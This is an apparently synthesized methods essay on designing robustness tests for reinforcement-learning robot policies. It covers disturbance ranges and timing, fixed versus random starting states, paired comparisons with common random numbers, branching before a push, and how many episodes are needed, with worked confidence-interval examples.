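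When a disturbance changes a mass or length, its direction is either an increase or a decrease. Glossop and colleagues found that shorter poles tended to be easier to control than longer ones, and that a small flying robot was harder to control when it was lighter. A test that only adds mass would miss the harder cases for the flying robot.

Physical units let readers judge the size of a disturbance and reproduce it elsewhere. A *Pusher* step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a force of 5 newtons for two steps changes the velocity of a freely moving 1-kilogram object by 5 × 0.1 / 1 = 0.5 metres per second. In a simulator with steps of 0.01 seconds, the same force for two steps changes it by only 0.1 metres per second. The tester should therefore report the duration in seconds and the mass of the object, since the same push changes the velocity of a 10-kilogram object by only a tenth as much.

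Giving units, however, doesn't make different disturbances comparable. A newton applied at the top of a pole tips it differently from a newton applied to the cart, and an error in an observed angle is measured in radians. Glossop and colleagues conclude that policies withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. There is no common scale for checking that these disturbances were equally severe, so the conclusion applies only to the ranges they chose.

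A limit on the size of a disturbance also has to specify which quantity is limited. The theorem by Eysenbach and Levine limits an average, so an adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. This difference can affect which method does better, as it did when Ashlag and colleagues compared one large wall with many small obstacles in grid-world tests.

### From harmless to unsolvable

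A test can't rank policies if they all succeed at every disturbance size or all fail at every size. Glossop and colleagues therefore varied each disturbance from sizes at which all or most methods succeeded to sizes at which all failed. The range has to suit the robot. Stanton and colleagues plotted results up to about 16 times the normal mass for a four-legged robot, but only up to about twice the normal mass for a one-legged hopper. Some disturbances have no useful range. Pinto and colleagues left their swimming robot out of the tests with changed mass and friction because these changes hardly affected it.

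The range of disturbance sizes also affects how results should be summarized. Stanton and colleagues point out that if the range includes sizes at which every method fails, all methods get the same low worst-case score. They suggest using the area under the degradation curve, which plots performance against disturbance size, because sizes with almost no return add almost nothing to the area. This works when returns are near zero or above. With a reward like *Pusher*'s, which is never positive, failures would dominate the area, and it would be better to plot a success rate.

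When every tested policy fails, the task may be impossible or the policies may be poor. Training a policy with the disturbance present can help distinguish these two cases. Glossop and colleagues made this comparison on the cart and pole. They trained PPO normally and with domain randomisation over a low, middle or high range of physical parameters, then multiplied the parameters (pole length, pole mass and cart mass) by 1.5 or 8. The table gives the error in holding the target position, so lower is better.

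| Test | Normal training | Low range | Middle range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.27 | 11.38 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Parameters × 8 | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.06 | 3.64 |

At 1.5 times the normal values, the policy trained on the high range does as well as the normal policy does on the unchanged task. The perturbed task is therefore solvable, and the normal policy's error of 17.27 reflects a weakness in that policy. At 8 times the normal values, the lowest error is still 3.64. The task could be impossible, or the four kinds of training may all have failed to find a solution.

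The normal policy's error is also lower at 8 times the normal values than at 1.5 times, possibly because episodes can end early, which gives the error less time to build up. A larger change doesn't always produce a worse score, so testing only two sizes could suggest the wrong trend.

A failed solvability check is weak evidence that a task is unsolvable, because training under a disturbance can itself go wrong. In another experiment, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP with various levels of random noise. Policies trained with little or no noise almost always did better, even in tests with high noise. When they added noise to the observations during training, returns fell to nearly zero. Anyone who used those policies for the check would have concluded that the task was unsolvable, even though policies trained without noise could still partly do it.

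A successful check can also overstate what the policy under test could achieve. A policy trained only with a heavy puck can learn to push hard every time. The policy under test has to handle both weights without being told which one it faces, and there may be no single policy that does both well. A policy trained across the whole range is a fairer reference. In the table, the policy trained on the high range is more robust but has a larger error on the unchanged task, 0.28 against 0.18.

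The tester can use arithmetic to find some mid-episode jumps that make the task impossible. If a puck resting on the goal jumps 15 centimetres away with five steps left, it has to return at an average of 60 centimetres per second. The tester should also make sure the puck doesn't land beyond the arm's reach or inside the arm, where the simulator may fling the overlapping bodies apart.

### When the disturbance arrives

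The mid-episode tests in the previous section all introduced the disturbance at a fixed time step. This is easy to reproduce, but fast and slow policies will be in different phases of the task at that step.

Suppose a fast policy touches the puck at step 10 and delivers it at step 40, while a slow one touches it at step 30 and delivers it at step 80. Both policies succeed in 90% of episodes if the puck jumps before contact, 60% if it jumps while the arm is pushing, and 70% if it jumps after delivery. For simplicity, this example ignores the shorter time left to recover after a late jump.

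| Timing of the jump | Fast policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 60% | 90% |
| Step 60 | 70% | 60% |
| Random step from 1 to 100 | 69% | 71% |
| When the puck is halfway to the goal | 60% | 60% |

The slow policy looks far more robust when the jump comes at step 20, but only because its arm hasn't reached the puck yet. When the jump comes at step 60, the order reverses.

Random timing weights each phase of the task by the time the policy spends in it. This suits a claim about bumps whose timing doesn't depend on the task, such as those from people walking past the table. A policy that finishes the push sooner is exposed to bumps for less time, which counts as a real advantage.

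Triggering the disturbance on an event, such as the puck passing the halfway point, lets the tester compare policies in the same phase of the task. However, a policy that never moves the puck that far is never disturbed, so the tester has to report how often the trigger fired and still count the episodes in which it didn't. Policies also reach the event at different times, so a fixed episode length gives slower policies less time to recover. Allowing every policy the same number of steps after the event removes this difference.

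Fixed timing works better when the disturbance comes before the policies have had time to reach very different states. Glossop and colleagues started all test episodes from the same state and applied the impulse two steps later, so it hit every policy in nearly the same situation. This makes the comparison fair, but the test covers only the first moments of balancing.

A walking robot goes through different phases within every stride. Pinto and colleagues found that a trained adversary acting on the foot of their hopping robot pushed horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary worked against gravity and reduced the friction. A push at a fixed step may catch one policy in the air and another on the ground, so its effect depends partly on the rhythm of the gait. Drawing the time at random over at least one full stride avoids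 this dependence.

### Random draws, a grid or a search

Testing a policy on disturbances drawn at random from a stated distribution gives an estimate of its average performance under that distribution, but is a poor way to find rare failures. If each draw has a 1% chance of making the policy fail, 100 independent draws have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing no failures.

A grid tests values at regular intervals. It shows where performance begins to fall, and everyone can repeat exactly the same test. But it can miss failures between the tested values. For example, eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart can all fall outside a 30-degree range in which the policy always fails. The number of environments also multiplies with each added parameter. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 environments, which requires 30,000 episodes per policy at 30 episodes each.

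Changing one parameter at a time takes less computation but can mislead. Glossop and colleagues found that most methods had a lower error when the pole's length and mass were scaled together than when only one was scaled. Pinto and colleagues varied mass and friction jointly and found that RARL had higher returns than ordinary training for most combinations, which supports a broader claim than a separate curve for each parameter would.

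An adversarial search looks for the disturbance that hurts a policy most. For the peg test, Eysenbach and Levine used CMA-ES to search for a single hole position. CMA-ES tries a batch of random candidates, moves towards the most harmful ones and repeats. Pinto and colleagues instead trained a second policy to choose a new force at every step, while the policy under test stayed fixed.

If a search finds a disturbance under which the policy succeeds 20% of the time, the policy's true worst-case success rate is at most 20%, apart from error and bias in the measurement. If the search finds nothing harmful, a better search might still find a harmful disturbance. A fair comparison needs a separate search for each policy, with the same number of trials, because a disturbance that harms one policy may be harmless to another.

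Gu and colleagues found that disturbances between 0.2 and 0.8 to a four-legged robot's observations lowered the return more when a language model chose them than when they were drawn uniformly at random. The range alone therefore doesn't fully describe the severity. The size limit also matters when searching for disturbances, because a strong enough adversary can always prevent the task from being done, as Pinto and colleagues note.

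### Tuning on the test

A robustness test should measure how well a policy handles changes it was not trained for. Stanton and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing policies under the same form of adversarial disturbance used in training. Pinto and colleagues' test with newly trained adversaries is an example, and they acknowledge that RARL did better in it because it had trained against similar adversaries. Their tests with changed mass and friction are stronger evidence of general robustness, because the adversary in training had applied only forces.

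Glossop and colleagues saw the same pattern. RARL and RAP each had a slight advantage against the disturbance they had trained with, which was strong forces on the pole for RARL and noise in the actions for RAP.

Test results can also influence a method when they are used to choose its settings, even if the disturbance never appears in training. Suppose a researcher tests ten settings that are equally robust, and each measured success rate has an independent standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 7.7 points above the true rate, while a baseline tested with only one setting will have no such upward bias.

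Stanton and colleagues trained SAC against an adversary that could shift the next state by at most a distance ε. They used one value of ε for all robots and tested with changed mass and friction, which the adversary didn't control. They also compared different values of ε on those same changes, and it is unclear from the paper whether they chose the shared value before that comparison. The chosen value worked well for three robots but didn't improve robustness for the other two.

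They propose a cleaner rule that needs no perturbed test, choosing the largest ε that doesn't noticeably reduce performance on the normal task. They say this would make the method behave much like plain SAC on the two difficult robots and keep most of the gain on the others. If a method can't be tuned this way, the researcher can tune it on one type of disturbance, such as changed mass, and test it on another, such as a wall. Holding back only some sizes of the same disturbance is a weaker test, because a setting that suits a 10-centimetre jump will probably suit a 12-centimetre one too.

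## Should every test episode start from the same state?

After choosing a disturbance, the tester has to decide where episodes begin. A fixed start uses the same state for every episode. Fresh draws use a new random state for each episode. A panel is a set of starts drawn once and reused for every policy. Results from a fixed start often vary less than results from the other two, but they only show how a policy performs from that one state.

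### Two parts of the spread

Let X be the score of one episode and S its starting state, and write m(S) for the average score of all episodes that begin in S. An episode's distance from the overall average J then splits in two:

X − J = (X − m(S)) + (m(S) − J).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the law of total variance:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(m(S)).

The cross term vanishes because the episodes from any one start average to m(S). The first term on the right is the variance within a start, which comes from sampled actions, random disturbances and simulator noise. The second is the start component, which is large when some starts are much harder than others.

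Suppose the pushing arm succeeds in 90% of episodes when the puck starts on the left half of the rectangle and in 50% when it starts on the right. With evenly spread starts, J is 0.7. A score of 1 or 0 with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance within a start is 0.09 on the left and 0.25 on the right, or 0.17 on average. Each half's success rate differs from J by 0.2, so the start component is 0.2² = 0.04, the rest of the total variance.

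If the tester fixes the start on the left, the measured variance no longer includes variation between starts and falls to 0.09. The standard error over 100 episodes is then 3 percentage points, against 4.6 with fresh draws. But the estimate converges to 90%, while J is 70%. Running 10,000 episodes reduces the standard error to 0.3 points but doesn't reduce the 20-point error. Fixing the start on the right would instead raise the measured variance to 0.25, because success and failure are equally likely there.

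### One episode run a hundred times

If the policy always takes its mean action, the simulator adds no noise and the disturbance is the same in every episode, a hundred episodes from the same starting state will be identical, as in the deterministic Atari simulator mentioned earlier. The standard deviation will be zero, the 95% interval will have zero width, and the success rate will be either 0% or 100%.

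Formulas for the uncertainty of a success rate assume independent episodes, so they can overstate the evidence when episodes repeat one another. After 100 successes in 100 independent episodes, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 97%, since a lower rate would produce 100 straight successes less than 5% of the time. If all 100 episodes are identical, they amount to a single success, and the same reasoning supports only a claim of at least 5%. Even that claim holds only if the tester drew the starting state at random. A tester can quickly check for repeats by counting the different returns among the 100 episodes.

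In Eysenbach and Levine's wall test, the nearly deterministic standard policy came close to this case. They also placed the blocks roughly along the perpendicular bisector of the line from the puck's start to the goal, so the wall lay across the path of a straight push.

To see how much the starting state could matter, suppose the standard policy always pushes straight, which fails from 20% of starting states because the wall is in the way. A more random policy gets past the wall in 60% of episodes from those states, but its randomness lowers its success rate from the other states to 85%.

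| Policy | One blocked start | All starts |
|---|---|---|
| Straight push | 0% | 80% |
| Random routes | 60% | 80% |

Testing from a single fixed start shows a 60-point gap between two policies that do equally well on the whole task. All of the variance in the straight pusher's scores comes from differences in the starting state, so fixing the start removes it.

A tester who wants to make a claim about walls across the direct route can still vary the starts by using the same rule to place the wall for each one. The wall then moves with the puck's starting position, and 100 episodes test 100 different pushes.

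A fixed start is the right choice for a machine that always begins in the same posture with the workpiece in the same fixture. It also suits debugging, when a programmer only wants to know whether a code change altered the result.

### A panel of starts

With m randomly drawn starts and k episodes from each, the variance of the average score is

(start component) / m + (variance within a start) / (m × k).

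Here are the standard errors for three ways of spending 100 episodes on the left-right example:

| Starts | Episodes per start | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 |

Running an episode from a new starting state therefore improves an estimate of J more than repeating a state already tested. Repeats help when the tester wants to know m(S) itself, for instance to map the region of starting states from which a policy fails.

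A panel of 100 starting states estimates a single policy's J no better than 100 fresh draws. The panel is better for comparing policies, because one that happens to be hard is usually hard for every policy.

But a developer who keeps adjusting a method against the same panel may end up with policies that suit those particular starts. The search method in *PEGASUS* (2013) deliberately scores all candidate policies on the same m random scenarios and looks for the best one. In a small grid world, where it tried all 4⁸ = 65,536 possible policies, it found good ones with surprisingly few scenarios, and their value approached the optimum as m grew. However, the winner's score on the scenarios used to select it tends to be too high, just as the best of ten tuned settings looks better than it is. The final comparison therefore needs a second panel that nobody has used for tuning.

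### Comparing two policies on the same starts

Let A and B be the scores of two policies from the same start, and let a and b be their distances from their own averages. The difference A − B then lies a − b from its average, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab.

Averaging over starts gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when both policies tend to do better than usual on the same starts, and zero when they run on separately drawn starts. It equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations.

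With standard deviations of 10 and a correlation of 0.7, the variance of each paired difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.7 × 10 × 10 = 60, instead of 200. With 50 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 1.1 instead of 2.0. To reach 1.1 with separate starts, each policy would need 167 episodes. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the gain as an effective sample size. If both standard deviations are equal, r paired runs with correlation ρ are equivalent to r / (1 − ρ) independent ones, so these 100 episodes give the same precision as 333 independent episodes.

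To get this benefit, the tester has to calculate the spread of the differences rather than combine the spreads of the two policies. Suppose two policies run once from each of 100 shared starts, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 60 | 15 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 20 |

Policy A succeeds in 75% of episodes and B in 65%. The difference is +1 on 15 starts, −1 on 5 and 0 on the other 80, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is 4.4 points, and the 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. Someone who ignored the pairing would add the two policies' variances, 0.1875 + 0.2275, and get an interval from −2.6 to 22.6 points, which includes zero.

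Sharma found the same contrast in an economic simulator, where a learning program set taxes with or without a universal basic income. Sharma used each of 22 seeds for one run with the basic income and one without. The average effect on the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, was −0.039. Pairing the runs by seed gave an interval of −0.052 to −0.027, whereas treating the 44 runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018.

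The correlations in that study ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and a robot test should not count on values that high. The study's seeds controlled the training as well as the simulation, and Sharma suggests that, for a given seed, training settled into much the same tax regime with or without the basic income. Two different control algorithms have no such reason to behave alike when they share a seed.

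### When pairing gains little

The share of score variance that comes from starts limits how much pairing can help. If two policies share their starts and all other randomness is independent, the covariance of their scores equals the covariance of their average scores from each start, m_A(S) and m_B(S). So if starts account for a share h of each policy's variance, the correlation can't exceed h. In the left-right example, h is 0.04 / 0.21, or 19%, so pairing can cut the variance of the score difference by at most 19%. A correlation of 0.7 requires starts to account for at least 70% of the variance, unless the policies share other sources of randomness.

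Pairing also doesn't help when the starts where one policy fails are unrelated to those where the other fails, or when every episode uses the same start, because the start then adds no variation for the scores to share. If one policy does well from starts on the left and the other from starts on the right, their scores are negatively correlated and pairing makes the comparison less precise. With a correlation of −0.3, the variance per pair in the earlier example rises from 200 to 260.

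With a very small panel, pairing can also widen the interval. The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 with five pairs but only 2.31 with two separate groups of five, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.31. With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.03 is enough.

When two policies are compared by the difference between their averages, the paired runs are enough to estimate how much pairing has gained. Sharing starts doesn't change either policy's own variance, so Var(A) + Var(B), calculated from the paired runs, estimates the variance that separate starts would have given. If Var(A − B) isn't clearly smaller, pairing has gained little. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), a study of simulated factories, call centres and warehouses, relays a textbook warning that the gain can be measured only by repeating the runs without pairing,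 which is too pessimistic for a difference between two averages.

### Keeping chance events matched

The correlation rises if the policies also share disturbance directions, sensor noise and action noise. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. Testers often try to do this by giving both policies the same evaluation seed. But a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, and what each number is used for depends on how the program runs.

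*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) uses a toy model of an epidemic to explain the problem. The first random number decides whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, the program uses the second number for that person's incubation period and the third to decide whether person 2 catches it. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation period and uses the second number for person 2 instead. Person 2 may then fall ill or stay healthy only because the numbers have shifted.

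The same thing can happen to the pushing arm. Suppose a version of the task ends on success, one generator supplies all the random numbers, and each policy samples seven torques per step. If policy A finishes its first episode in 60 steps and policy B takes 100, A uses 420 random numbers for its actions and B uses 700. The program then draws the second start from a different point in the sequence for each policy, so only the first episode has matching starts, even though the policies share a seed.

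Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, note that runs with a shared seed quickly lose their covariance once they first differ. They gave every kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and moved each stream to a known position at every time step. For some uses, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given standard error more than tenfold. Their disease models follow many individuals, each facing many chance events, so the reduction may be much smaller in a test with one robot.

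For a robot test, the simplest remedy is to use separate generators for starts, disturbances, sensor noise and actions, and to reseed each one from the episode number at the beginning of every episode. Buffalo and colleagues go further and recommend counter-based generators such as Philox, which calculate each random number directly from a label such as "evaluation seed 3, episode 17, action noise, step 20, joint 4". Extra draws elsewhere in the program then can't change that number.

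The label shouldn't contain the state or the action. *PEGASUS* includes a grid-world experiment with a simulator that deliberately scrambled each random number differently for every state and action. The search found worse policies with it than with the normal simulator. In a robot test, such scrambling would give two nearly identical policies unrelated random numbers as soon as their states differed slightly, which would remove most of the benefit of pairing.

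The tester also has to decide which events count as the same, and Buffalo and colleagues stress that no program can make this choice automatically. Suppose the puck jumps halfway to the goal, a point one policy reaches at step 25 and another at step 50. Labelling the direction by episode gives both policies the same jump, while labelling it by step gives them different ones. Even a jump in the same direction, such as left, could help one policy and hurt the other, because the pucks may be in different places. Defining the direction relative to the goal avoids this.

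A tester can check whether two runs share the same random numbers by comparing a policy with an exact copy of itself. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), a study of methods for choosing among generated answers, uses the same random draws for every method. When one method's settings make its decisions identical to the baseline's, the two scores match exactly. A robot tester can also run the disturbance code with the disturbance size set to zero, which should reproduce the nominal episode exactly. A mismatch means the code has shifted some random numbers, but a match doesn't prove that every event is aligned.

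### Branching just before a push

Two policies that start from the same state diverge after step 0. By step 20 they may be in different phases of the task, like the fast and slow policies in the previous section. The difference in their scores then reflects more than how well they recover.

The tester can measure the effect of the push on each policy by splitting the episode in two:

1. Run the policy from a panel start until just before the push.
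2. Save the complete state of the simulator, the random-number generators and any memory the policy has.
3. Continue without the push and record the score.
4. Restore the saved state, apply the push, continue with the same random numbers and record the score again.

Both branches have the same history, so everything that happened before the push cancels out of the difference. Over 100 starts, the results might look like this:

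| | Succeeds with the push | Fails with the push |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the push** | 55 | 25 |
| **Fails without the push** | 15 | 5 |

The success rate falls from 80% to 70%. Separate nominal and perturbed episodes would show the same 10-point drop, but not that the push turned 25 successes into failures and 15 failures into successes. A push that only turned 10 successes into failures would give the same two rates. A push in a random direction can plausibly turn a failure into a success, because many jumps bring the puck closer to the goal. Buffalo and colleagues similarly sort simulated infections into those that a vaccine prevents, those that happen regardless and those that never happen. Their method also works only if both branches use the same random number for the same event.

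If the policy samples its actions, matched noise doesn't remove chance completely, because the same random torque acts on a different arm posture after the push. Averaging several continuations of each branch gives a better estimate of the effect from that starting state.

Branching measures how much the push harms a policy in the states that the policy reaches on its own. As with any drop in score, the tester should report the undisturbed score alongside it. To compare two policies, the tester subtracts the push's effect on one from its effect on the other at each starting state, then analyses these paired differences.

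This still doesn't put the policies in the same state at the moment of the push. One policy may lose little because it always keeps the arm close behind the puck, which is a real advantage in use but not a better recovery. To test recovery alone, the tester can save states from both policies and run each policy from all of them. Some of those states will be unfamiliar to the policy being run, so it makes sense to save equal numbers from each policy and report the results separately according to which policy produced the state.

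A heavier puck or a wall is present from the beginning, so the branches separate at step 0, and branching is the same as running both environments from the same starting state.

### Making a test repeatable

Branching requires the restored simulation to continue exactly as the original would have. Restoring positions and velocities may not be enough, because a simulator can also store the activation of its motors, forces still acting on a body, and the clock that triggers the push. Many simulators calculate contact forces by refining the previous step's solution until the error is small, so a different first guess can give a slightly different force. The surrounding program may also store its own step counter or the last action. The tester can check all this at once by restoring a state, continuing without the push, and comparing the result with the original episode to the last digit.

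Both branches also have to use the same kind of action, sampled or mean, and the tester should report which. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) scored two kinds of simple policy both ways on six simulated robots. Mean actions scored higher in all twelve cases. The gap was about 1% for a swimming robot but reached 16% for a four-legged one, where one policy scored 3,980 with sampled actions and 4,607 with mean actions. These tasks were unperturbed, and sampling may help instead when there is a wall on the route.

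The scaling of observations can also change unnoticed. Many training programs subtract a running average from each observation and divide by a running standard deviation. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) did this for all its policies. If these statistics keep updating during the test, the policy gradually changes, and its score depends on which episodes came earlier. A series of perturbed episodes could also adapt the scaling to the disturbance. Freezing the statistics at the end of training prevents this.

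Simulators that run on graphics processors may not repeat exactly even when everything is restored. They add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can differ between runs, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In standard double precision, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The discrepancies in a simulation are usually tiny, but contact can magnify them, for instance when a fingertip barely touches the puck in one run and barely misses it in the next. The tester can measure this variation by running the undisturbed branch twice. If the two copies differ as much as the disturbed and undisturbed branches do, the tester can't determine the effect of the push from a single start and needs to average over many.

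### Policies that work only from familiar starts

Several studies found that policies work better from some starting states than from others, so the use of a fixed start matters. *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012) describes tests on a pendulum and a simulated HIV treatment from starts that differed from those in training. Neural-network policies could fall far short of a reference policy after even small changes to the start. Policies that search ahead through possible actions did better, so how much the start matters depends on the kind of policy as well as the task.

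In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of starting states used in training. In their main continuous task, an arm throws a ball into a box whose position changes with the starting state. They tested the policies on 100 new starting states, then multiplied the initial state by up to 100 to move it outside the usual range. The table gives the average return, where values closer to zero are better.

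| Starts in training | Usual range | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Most of the improvement came with the first five training starts. When Zhang and colleagues added four wrong boxes, however, even 100 training starts left a gap in performance between familiar and new starts. With a single training start, performance on new starts in this harder task rose slightly, then fell as training continued. Testing only from the training start would not have shown this decline.

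An easier task, in which a two-link arm reaches for a point, showed no such pattern. Policies trained on one starting state scored −11.3 and those trained on 100 scored −11.4, but those trained on two scored −27.2. The low score may come from an unlucky pair of starting states or a bad training run, since each result averages only five runs.

A policy can also train from thousands of different starting states and still experience only a narrow range, if those states are all similar. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this in standard walking tasks, where the robot always begins upright and close to its normal gait. Their walker walked well from those states, but small disturbances made it fall and it couldn't get up. A swimming robot couldn't turn back after they changed its heading.

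They then widened the range of starts, for example by having the walker begin some episodes lying on the ground. Policies trained this way could recover from large pushes, although training had included no such pushes. The new tasks also had different rewards, masses and motor strengths, so comparing them with the standard versions doesn't isolate the effect of the starts. The most useful comparison is therefore with policies trained from a narrow range of starts but without the standard rule that ends an episode when the robot falls.

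In the push test, all robots began with the same positions and velocities. The test could still expose policies with narrow experience, because the push carried the robot into unfamiliar states. But it couldn't measure how much the result would vary with the starting state.

Testing on new starts from the training distribution doesn't reveal this kind of narrowness. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 walkers with PPO and tested each for 20 episodes, using new seeds but the same distribution of starts. Without added noise, the average return in four sets of tests was between 3,679 and 3,756, above the training return of 3,129, so the new seeds caused no visible loss. The training return may have been lower because the policy was still exploring, so a fairer check would test the finished policy in the same way on old and new starts. When they varied the robot's mass, friction, gravity and wind,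 the return fell to 2,462 at the strongest setting in that comparison.

A tester who wants to detect both problems needs one panel of starting states from the training distribution and another from a wider range, with separate results for each. The tester also needs to check that the task is still possible from every start in the wider panel.

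## How many test episodes does each trained policy need?

Running more episodes makes a score more precise, but slowly. For one trained policy at one disturbance size, the standard error of the mean return is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the return between episodes and n is the number of independent episodes. If s is 14, 25 episodes give a standard error of 2.8, and 100 episodes give 1.4. This standard error does not include differences between training seeds.

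For a success rate, s equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true rate, so the tester doesn't have to measure s. The standard error is then √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5, the rate used in the table. The third column is for the difference between two policies tested on separate episodes. The last column gives the true difference that such a comparison would detect 80% of the time, about 2.8 standard errors of the difference.

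| Episodes per policy | 95% half-width, one policy | 95% half-width, difference | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The figures for 10 episodes are rough because they assume the number of successes follows a normal distribution. At a true success rate of 0.9, the half-widths are 40% smaller. Running both policies from the same starting states can also reduce the values in the last two columns.

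### Intervals for small counts

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5, the interval contains it 89.1% of the time with 10 episodes, 95.1% with 17, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Adding an episode can make the interval less reliable because successes come only in whole numbers.

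The Wilson interval avoids most of this trouble. It keeps every possible true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p itself. If p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact interval uses the binomial probabilities directly, with no bell curve. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider. These are the three intervals, in percent, for a few results:

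| Successes | Usual | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19 to 81 | 24 to 76 | 19 to 81 |
| 9 of 10 | 71 to 109 | 60 to 98 | 55 to 100 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100 | 72 to 100 | 69 to 100 |
| 20 of 30 | 50 to 84 | 49 to 81 | 47 to 83 |

The usual formula gives an impossible rate of 109% in the second row and complete certainty after ten episodes in the third. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Jeffreys interval, for samples of 40 or fewer. They also found that the Wilson interval's reliability can drop sharply when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. The *Confidence intervals* page in NIST's statistics handbook offers the exact method for very small samples or very few failures. Wilson is a good default for a robustness test, and the exact interval is safer for a claim that a policy almost never fails.

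Resampling doesn't help with extreme success rates. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robot policies, draws n outcomes with replacement from the n recorded ones, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this 10,000 times. This bootstrap works reasonably well for middling rates. But if all 50 episodes succeeded, every resample also contains 50 successes, so the interval has zero width.

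The earlier bound of 97% after 100 straight successes comes from the rule of three. After n independent episodes without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Thirty episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that a level other than 95% may be justified in small preliminary studies.

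The rule comes up often in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. The same question applies to the pushing arm. If the success criterion checks only where the puck ends up, 300 episodes without a failure don't show how often the arm struck the wall on the way.

### What published episode counts can resolve

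Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a reported rate was calculated from. Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the other 43.

Reported episode counts vary widely. Eysenbach and Levine used 10 episodes in their button test, enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 60 percentage points. They used 100 in their wall test, enough to distinguish "often" from "almost never" for its single starting state. *Beyond Reconstruction* used 50 episodes per task on two benchmarks and 300 on a third. For two policies with rates near 0.5, the comparison has a half-width of 20 points with 50 episodes and 8 points with 300. Ashlag and colleagues ran 200 episodes per policy, enough to estimate each policy's rate to within 7 points.

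*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, runs 10 episodes per task and warns that the success rate on a single task is then only a coarse indicator. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences below 10 points, but 100 is too few for most such differences. At a success rate of 0.5, 100 episodes give a 95% confidence interval of ±10 points for each policy's rate and ±14 points for the difference between two policies. Detecting a true 10-point difference 80% of the time takes about 390 episodes per policy.

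Averages over many tasks are more precise than results for single tasks. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) measured this precision by resampling from 50 recorded episodes on each of 54 task variants. With six episodes drawn per variant, 324 in all, 95% of the overall scores fell between 30.65 and 38.51. Two systems that differ by 3 points under that protocol may therefore be equally good. In a robustness test with 30 episodes at each of ten disturbance sizes, the confidence interval for the average across all ten sizes has a half-width of at most 6 points, compared with up to 18 points for the result at any single size.

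Two success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30 trials per task on a real robot. When the task was to remove the lid from a dish, its method succeeded 20 times and a competing method 10 times. The 95% Wilson intervals, 49 to 81% and 19 to 51%, overlap slightly. But the difference is 33 points with a standard error of 12, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 57 points and excludes zero. Thirty trials were enough to detect this difference because it was so large.

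### Returns with two peaks

A disturbance often splits episodes into two groups, with few returns in between. If the policy recovers, the return is almost normal. If it can't recover, for example because a pole has tipped too far or a puck has rolled out of reach, it collects poor rewards for the rest of the episode.

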